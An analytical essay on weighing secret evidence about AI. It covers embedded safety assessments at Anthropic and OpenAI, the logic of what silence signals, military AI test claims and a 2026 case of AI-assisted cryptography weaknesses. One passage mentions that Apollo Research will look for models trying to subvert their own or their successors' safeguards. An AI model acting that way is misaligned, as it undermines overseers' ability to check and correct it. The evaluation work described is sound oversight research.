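In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further and give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, carried a Reuters report that as late as October 5 both companies still wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports. Both companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company staff to watch the evaluators work.

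Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15. OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three of them, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, test AI models for dangerous behavior. The fourth, Goodfire, studies what happens inside models as they compute.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff with offices, company computers and internal tools; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, records and employees, depending on the assessor |
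| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | A few agreed questions for each assessor |
| Who pays | METR takes no money from AI companies | Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers its computing |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may dispute cuts in public | Confidential material, including evidence; Apollo and Transluce may explain how cuts affected their conclusions |
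| Delay | None reported | OpenAI may request one |
| Veto | None | None over whole reports, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Anthropic's redaction terms are narrower in scope than OpenAI's. Anthropic can insist on a cut only if the passage falls into a category that it and METR defined beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic's promise that METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the contents. OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove any "non-public information", which covers nearly everything an assessor would seek inside access to see.

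The main information Anthropic withholds from its six evaluators is model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but that it generally tries to share such details when they really matter to an assessment. The evaluators' own colleagues can't see their work either, including METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR is funded by donations from individuals, philanthropies and public bodies.

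Anthropic gives METR better terms than other outside evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. So a reader who sees that "independent evaluators" examined an Anthropic claim has to find out which tier they were in.

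Funding varies too. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of evaluation. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic is paying the firm that will judge it, and that Anthropic concedes in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. The concession is to Anthropic's credit, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, which accounting firms have long had too.

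OpenAI's assessors have narrower jobs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR proposed. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training. Because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* compares its role to contract work.

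Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most candid account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will see raw reasoning, a large number of transcripts and at least one internal-only model. Transluce says outright that this is not comparable to employee-like access. It may not publish its results on internal-only models, so the public will learn least about the models it can't test. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also list the access it requested and say whether OpenAI agreed to each request, which is an excellent idea because readers can then treat refusals as evidence too.

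The most unusual term bars Apollo from publishing what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team reran a test after a bad score and kept only the better score. If the logs of the first run are gone and OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't tell readers about the bad score.

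Critics have mostly objected that these terms fall short of the promised employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complains that assessors can talk freely only to pre-approved employees and cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI approves many of the assessors' staff. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

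The critics are right that this falls well short of what was promised in September. It is still a large improvement on the contracts of a year earlier, because Apollo and Transluce can now describe their own terms. When an assessor can say what it asked for and didn't get, readers can discount its conclusions accordingly, which they couldn't do if it had to keep its contract secret.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, publishes AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for outside assessments. The standard gives evaluators a way to describe the conditions they work under, but it does not yet determine those conditions. Transluce will use it to document the terms it worked under. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels, ranging from short audits of a single system to continuous checks that would catch a company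 trying to deceive its auditors. Six weeks of access to selected models belongs near the bottom of that scale.

Most of these arrangements are for checking that models are safe, not that they perform as well as advertised. None of the four assessments at OpenAI would test a claim that an agent can complete 70% of day-long tasks. But assessors could use the same access to test such claims. METR has published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, a capability claim that no outsider could check from public scores.

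### What silence suggests

Secrecy has benefits. If rivals could copy a model the day after its release, fewer companies would pay to train one. People could also misuse some of the material, and there is no known way to keep published model weights from those who would. But secrecy also hides weak results, and outsiders can't tell whether a company is protecting its investment or avoiding embarrassment.

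In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied a similar problem and explained why buyers can take silence about quality as a bad sign. Suppose companies' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, any company can prove its score for free, and buyers at first assume that a silent company is average. Every company above 50 then publishes. Buyers lower their estimate for the silent companies to 25, so those between 25 and 50 publish too. This continues until only the worst companies have nothing to gain by publishing.

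Now suppose that publishing hurts a company as much as losing c points would, because competitors learn from what it publishes. A company with a score of t publishes only if t − c is at least the average score of the silent companies, which is t/2 if every company below t stays silent. Companies therefore stay silent if they score below 2c. If c is 10, only companies below 20 stay silent, so silence is a strong sign of a poor result. If c is 50, the threshold rises to 100, so no company publishes and buyers can't infer anything about a company's score from its silence.

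Real buyers are less alert than the buyers in this model, and a company may be silent because it never ran the test. But the model is still useful for judging AI claims. A company gives up a lot by releasing an AI system's weights, so a reader can't infer much when it keeps them secret. Disclosing the number of attempts behind a score is easy, so a company that won't do it is more likely to have an unflattering answer.

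### Checking the excuse

A reader can test a stated reason against each missing item separately, since companies tend to offer one reason for a whole pile of omissions:

- Would releasing this particular item cause the harm the company describes?
- Could the company cut a few lines or a few tasks instead of withholding the lot?
- Does it publish the same kind of item when the result is good?
- Has the reason expired, as IBM's did when the match ended?
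- Has an outsider seen the item, and was that outsider free to complain?

When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, it judged the redactions partly by their scope and by whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them.

An omission that fails these questions may still be innocent. Lawyers withhold harmless material out of caution, and a small team may not have had time to clean up its files. The claim may also be false even if the omission passes. The reader learns only whether the secrecy needs further explanation.

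Suppose the company with the 70% claim says it is keeping its evidence private to protect trade secrets and prevent contamination. Trade secrecy is a fair reason to withhold the scaffold's code, and contamination is a fair reason to withhold most, but not all, of the 50 tasks. Neither reason justifies withholding the number of attempts at each task, the results by task number, or the number of agent variants the company tried before it picked this one. A competitor could do little with those figures. If the company withholds them too, a reader would be wise to treat the 70% as the best of an unknown number of tries.

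## When military or intelligence secrecy applies

A company that keeps its evidence secret can release it later, as IBM eventually did with Deep Blue's logs, but people who work on classified systems usually can't. In the United States, revealing classified information about codes and code-breaking carries up to ten years in prison, so an engineer who knows a critic is wrong may have to stay silent.

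The law can also stop outsiders from repeating a test. US law restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, even if a private citizen works it out alone. A researcher who tested whether an AI could help design a nuclear weapon could face prosecution for publishing the results. For most military systems, the obstacle is simply that outsiders don't have the aircraft or the sensor data.

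Officials decide which evidence about a classified AI system the public sees. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, forbids them to classify information to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, but they apply that rule to their own agencies. They can also release the flattering parts of a secret record and keep the rest classified. Companies also release evidence selectively, but their customers can often check the claims by trying the product.

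### Two dogfights

DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program in 2019 to develop AI that pilots could trust in close air combat. At its AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, AI agents flew simulated F-16s against each other, and the winning agent then defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, according to DARPA (2023). The agent, built by a small company called Heron Systems, won 5–0. DARPA streamed the contest online.

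Anyone could watch the five fights and check the score. If the AI and the pilot had been evenly matched, the AI would have had only about a 3% chance of winning all five. But the simulator gave the AI the opponent's exact position, which a real fighter's sensors can't always do. The AI also made head-on gun attacks, which air force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. The result is strong evidence that this agent could beat this pilot in this simulator, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in a real aircraft.

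The ACE team next put AI agents into the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, and made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. That September, the X-62A fought a human pilot in another F-16 over California. When DARPA revealed the dogfight in April 2024, officials withheld the win-loss record for "national security reasons", according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). Ryan Hefron, the program's manager, said only that the agents "performed well" and that the purpose was to show that such tests could be done safely.

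The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* gives some support for the safety claim. Pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the AI but never had to during the dogfights. Readers can conclude that an AI flew a real fighter in close combat without an emergency takeover, which the 2020 trials could not show. They can't tell who won, but the missing result doesn't suggest a defeat, because military officials have reason to hide a good result from rivals as well as a bad one.

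A few weeks later, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall assessed the AI's performance on a May 2, 2024, flight in the X-62A. He had ridden in the aircraft and tried three versions of the AI in 10 to 12 situations against a pilot with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience. "It was roughly an even fight," he said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He also said the AI would have done better than a less experienced pilot, according to DefenseScoop, but the flight had not tested this.

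Even an exact count would have left the AI's true win rate uncertain. Six wins in 12 fights would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 25% to 75%, and one version of the AI might have won most of them. Kendall also had a program to promote, because the tests support the Air Force's plan for autonomous drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. Still, if the head of the service could describe that contest as even, officials could probably have described the earlier one in similarly rough terms.

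### Figures without a method

Military claims about targeting and planning often give a striking number but few other details. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, uses AI to help find targets in images and other intelligence. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven's software, could match a targeting cell that had needed about 2,000 people during the Iraq war.

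That claim is about staffing, and a small team working quickly can still pick the wrong targets. Bloomberg reported the same year that people in the corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Without the test images, readers can't tell whether these tanks were typical or unusually hard to identify. They also can't tell how much the people using Maven corrected its mistakes.

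The US Air Force's DASH experiments test software that suggests battle plans. After the third one, in 2025, the Air Force announced that the best software produced plans up to 90% faster than traditional methods and that 97% of them were viable, compared with 48% of the plans people made. The 97% is for "best-in-class" software, so it may be the highest of several scores, while the human figure may be an average. The result also depended heavily on who decided what counted as viable. A reader would need the scenarios, the grading rules and the other software's scores to judge the comparison. Earlier that year, Major General Robert Claude said that the AI in a DASH experiment produced plans faster, but that not all of them were viable.

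The Pentagon has an independent office for checking such claims, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic tests of weapons and reports to Congress every year. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 46. The law still requires it to report, but with half the staff it must oversee fewer tests or examine each one less closely. Even before the cuts, it had begun to keep some findings in an unpublished edition of its report. If the public edition doesn't criticize an AI system, the system may have done well, the criticism may be in the unpublished edition, or the office may never have examined the system.

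### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the joint statement, which OpenAI published on its website, the companies did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when, but did not say whether the law prevented them from disclosing more.

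VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that AI companies began private talks in the summer with the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

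The Trump administration asked AI companies to pause their cryptography research, partly because officials feared that China could steal it. Accounts of the request differ. The New York Times reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend the research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The Financial Times reported a narrower request, that only small teams working closely with the agency continue the research, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied.

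OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes this from a report in The Information. But the December 5 statement suggests that some testing continues, since the companies defend it as good practice and argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries.

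The public pieced the story together over about a week. The dates below come from Matishak and Martin (2026), *Feds*, and thezvi, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 30 | The Information reports Chen's instruction. Anthropic publishes its unrelated papers on lattices. |
| December 2 | The NSA announces that AI companies have disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use. It urges operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. |
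| December 3 | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls the discovery new and valid. Google and Mozilla announce moves away from P-256, a widely used encryption standard. |
| December 4 | Martin Shkreli, as a prank, claims that somebody has proved that ordinary computers can efficiently solve everything quantum computers can. Chen has to deny it. |
| December 5 | OpenAI and Anthropic confirm that they found the weaknesses. |

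The official messages were hard to reconcile. The NSA warned of "a significant threat" on December 2, but in a joint statement with two other agencies the same day it ruled out an "immediate and widespread" one. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and that people should not underestimate the news. HeadTopics reported in *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography* that Bitcoin and the shares of cryptocurrency companies fell. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), by December 5 the government and the companies were coordinating their statements to calm people down.

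The market fall is not evidence about the discovery, because traders were reacting to the same hints as everyone else. They had reason to worry, since cryptocurrency wallets depend on the type of cryptography that most people suspected was affected.

### Reading the NSA's list

Most of those hints point to elliptic-curve cryptography. It turns a secret number into a public point on a curve, and its security depends on how hard it is to work backward from the point to the number. P-256 and Curve25519 are popular curves that use numbers of about 256 bits. The best publicly known general attack on either curve takes about 2^128 steps.

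In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) concluded from the NSA's technical advice that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The agency had told operators to look for methods outside its approved lists, including elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, which use larger numbers than 256-bit curves. It still allowed P-384 and RSA as temporary measures.

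Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident, and rightly argued that the NSA's list alone proves little about whether there was a new attack. The agency's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, so it might have published much the same list without one.

Other clues support Valsorda. NBC News cited an unnamed person who said that unreleased research had sharply shortened the time attackers would need to break P-256 and Curve25519. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) writes that a source he considers reliable told him P-256 was "broken". The two sources could be the same person, or one could have been repeating the other, so the reports may not be independent.

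Google's plans are more informative. On March 15, 2027, its Chrome browser will stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for websites. Fear of quantum computers doesn't explain why Google singled out P-256, because a large quantum computer would also break P-384 and RSA. Google could be following the NSA's list, but it is also one of the companies that reported progress to the agency. A weakness in 256-bit curves is therefore the best guess, though Cybernews' *No longer a drill* quotes cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi's warning that it "remains a hypothesis".

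### Weighing the indirect evidence

Two rival companies reported discoveries, which is more convincing than a report from one. Suppose each company's researchers would still believe in a false attack one time in 20 after checking it. If their mistakes were independent, both companies would be wrong only one time in 400. But the risk would be closer to one in 20 if similar models led both teams into the same subtle error. The companies also published a single text, coordinated with the government, and readers have only the companies' word that the teams worked separately.

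They also did not say they had found the same weakness. If the discoveries are different, neither confirms the other, though it would still be unlikely that both were false.

Britain's NCSC has considerable expertise and access to secret information. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists of the encryption attack that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." But *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse referred journalists to the NSA when they asked who had made it. HeadTopics goes too far in calling his statement an "independent confirmation". It is excellent evidence if British mathematicians worked through the attack themselves, but adds much less if Whitehouse was relaying an NSA briefing.

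The companies are also spending money as if the threat were real. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but have brought the move forward to the first half of 2027. Cloudflare has moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027 and hopes to finish most critical systems by the end of March, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. Rushing this work takes engineers away from other projects and risks breaking things.

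These actions show that the companies believe the warning, and Cloudflare's is especially useful evidence because Cloudflare doesn't claim to have found anything. But they all had to make this change eventually because of quantum computers, so if the warning is false, they will only have paid extra to hurry. Cloudflare was also acting on what others had told it, so its decision isn't a separate check of the mathematics.

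All the parties had reasons to want to be believed. Such a discovery makes an AI company look powerful, and Metz reported that Anthropic's stock price rose during the earlier rumors. The announcement also helped OpenAI and Anthropic argue against a pause in their research. But they were also admitting that their models could be dangerous, which invites regulation, and they had shown their findings to an agency well equipped to detect a false claim.

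The NSA has wanted organizations to adopt post-quantum cryptography for years, so an alarming discovery was useful to it. But the agency also breaks foreign codes, and it would lose intelligence if it persuaded the whole world to abandon a weak one. Its record gives readers reasons to trust it and to doubt it. In the 1970s it helped IBM strengthen a cipher called DES without explaining the changes, and critics suspected a back door. Academics later found that the design resisted an attack they had only just discovered. In the 2000s the agency promoted a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which researchers showed could contain a back door, and NIST eventually withdrew it.

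Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA already knew about the weakness when it dropped P-256 from its approved list in 2015. Wang asks how the NSA could otherwise be confident so soon that nobody would extend the attack to P-384. The question is reasonable, but Wang's suspicion is speculation, and the NSA may simply regard P-384 as the best temporary option. If Wang were right, the weakness would still be real, but it would be wrong to call it new.

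Taken together, this is good evidence that the researchers found something real. A shared mistake or a bluff would have had to get past two rival companies and the NSA, all of which would lose credibility when the truth came out.

Secrecy is poor evidence about the size of the discovery. Schneier points out that cryptographers call a method broken if any attack is faster than it should be. If an attack on P-256 took 2^100 steps instead of 2^128, a machine performing a trillion steps a second would need about 40 billion years. If it took 2^64 steps, the same machine would finish in about seven months. Both would count as breaks, and the public statements don't distinguish between them. int08h adds that an attack might also need many signatures from one device, or a huge table computed in advance, which would make it much less useful to criminals than one that needed only the public key.

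The AI's contribution is just as uncertain. The companies credit "researchers" who were testing models, while Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the models found the flaws. The joint statement is consistent with both a model producing a complete attack from one prompt and mathematicians using a model for months to test their own ideas.

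Nor can anyone estimate how reliably the models find such weaknesses, because the companies haven't disclosed how many methods they attacked, how many attempts failed or what the work cost. A bank that wants to know whether AI will break its next encryption method needs those figures more than the name of the current method.

### Secrecy and its costs

The best reason for withholding the attack is that replacing cryptography takes years, during which criminals could use a published attack. Hurst gives the example of DNSSEC, which protects internet addresses from forgery. The US government told its agencies to adopt it by December 2009, and NIST can still find federal domains without it. Spies can also record encrypted traffic today and read it later, so every month of delay in publishing the attack may protect some secrets.

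Defenders can also do most of their work without knowing the details of a flaw. Valsorda and Hurst disagree about what the NSA's list implies, but they recommend nearly the same steps, starting with post-quantum protection for data that must stay secret for years. This greatly weakens the usual argument that people need to see a flaw to fix it.

But secrecy may not last. Schneier expects OpenAI's pause to help for only a few months, until open-source models catch up. In the meantime, defenders have to act on contradictory hints. Prince told people to assume that RSA was affected, while the NSA still allowed RSA as a temporary measure. An operator whose equipment can't yet use post-quantum signatures needs to know whose position to follow.

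Secret controls can also outlast the emergency that justified them. int08h recalls that in the 1980s the NSA sought a standing committee to review academic cryptography papers before publication. VandeHei reports that the agency now examines unreleased AI models more closely than the public knew and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He approves of the cooperation but compares it to "a secret regulatory regime". If the report is accurate, a company's silence about a model is harder to interpret, because the model may have done badly or officials may have asked the company not to discuss it.

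On balance, the companies are right to withhold the method for now. The case for withholding the names of the affected algorithms is much weaker. The NSA's list and Google's plans have already shown attackers where to look, and defenders could use the names to decide which systems to replace first.

### Partial remedies

The government could give a few outside cryptographers security clearances and let them examine the findings. They could publish answers to questions agreed in advance, such as whether the attack works, whether "no immediate threat" is accurate, and how much the AI contributed. The group of cryptographers that reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers has urged AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they put into each. That information would be useful even if only cleared reviewers could see the details.

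People who receive a security clearance usually have to submit later writing on the subject for government review, so some of the best cryptographers might refuse one. Those who accept may be unable to answer follow-up questions.

Legislators can ask for secret briefings, as two members of Congress did just before Anthropic released its lattice papers. They wanted to know whether advanced models could break encryption and what agencies needed to protect their networks, according to MeriTalk. Congress can respond to what it learns by changing budgets or laws, but its members can't share the evidence with voters. Few members could spot a mistake in an attack on elliptic curves, so they would need their own experts at the briefing.

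The companies could also offer some public evidence without revealing the method. A cryptographic commitment would fix the text of their findings now, and a zero-knowledge proof might show that an attack stays within a stated limit on computing resources. They could also solve one of the elliptic-curve problems that Certicom, a cryptography company, published in 1997. Solving one far larger than any solved publicly would demonstrate progress, but it would also reveal to other governments how far the companies had got, so officials might reasonably object.

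Finally, officials can set a date for releasing the evidence. Under Executive Order 13526, they must choose a date or event for declassification when they classify something, normally within ten years, though they can extend this to 25. If officials classified the X-62A's win-loss record in 2023 under the usual limit, it could stay secret until 2033, when few people would still be interested in how that software performed.

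In the cryptography case, it would be better to tie publication to an event. The companies could promise to publish their methods once the major browsers and operating systems had stopped relying on the affected algorithms, with an outside panel to judge when that had happened. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish some of the evidence much sooner, when they finish moving their own systems off those algorithms in 2027. This could include the number of attempts, the computing cost and a description of what people contributed, which would give an attacker little help.
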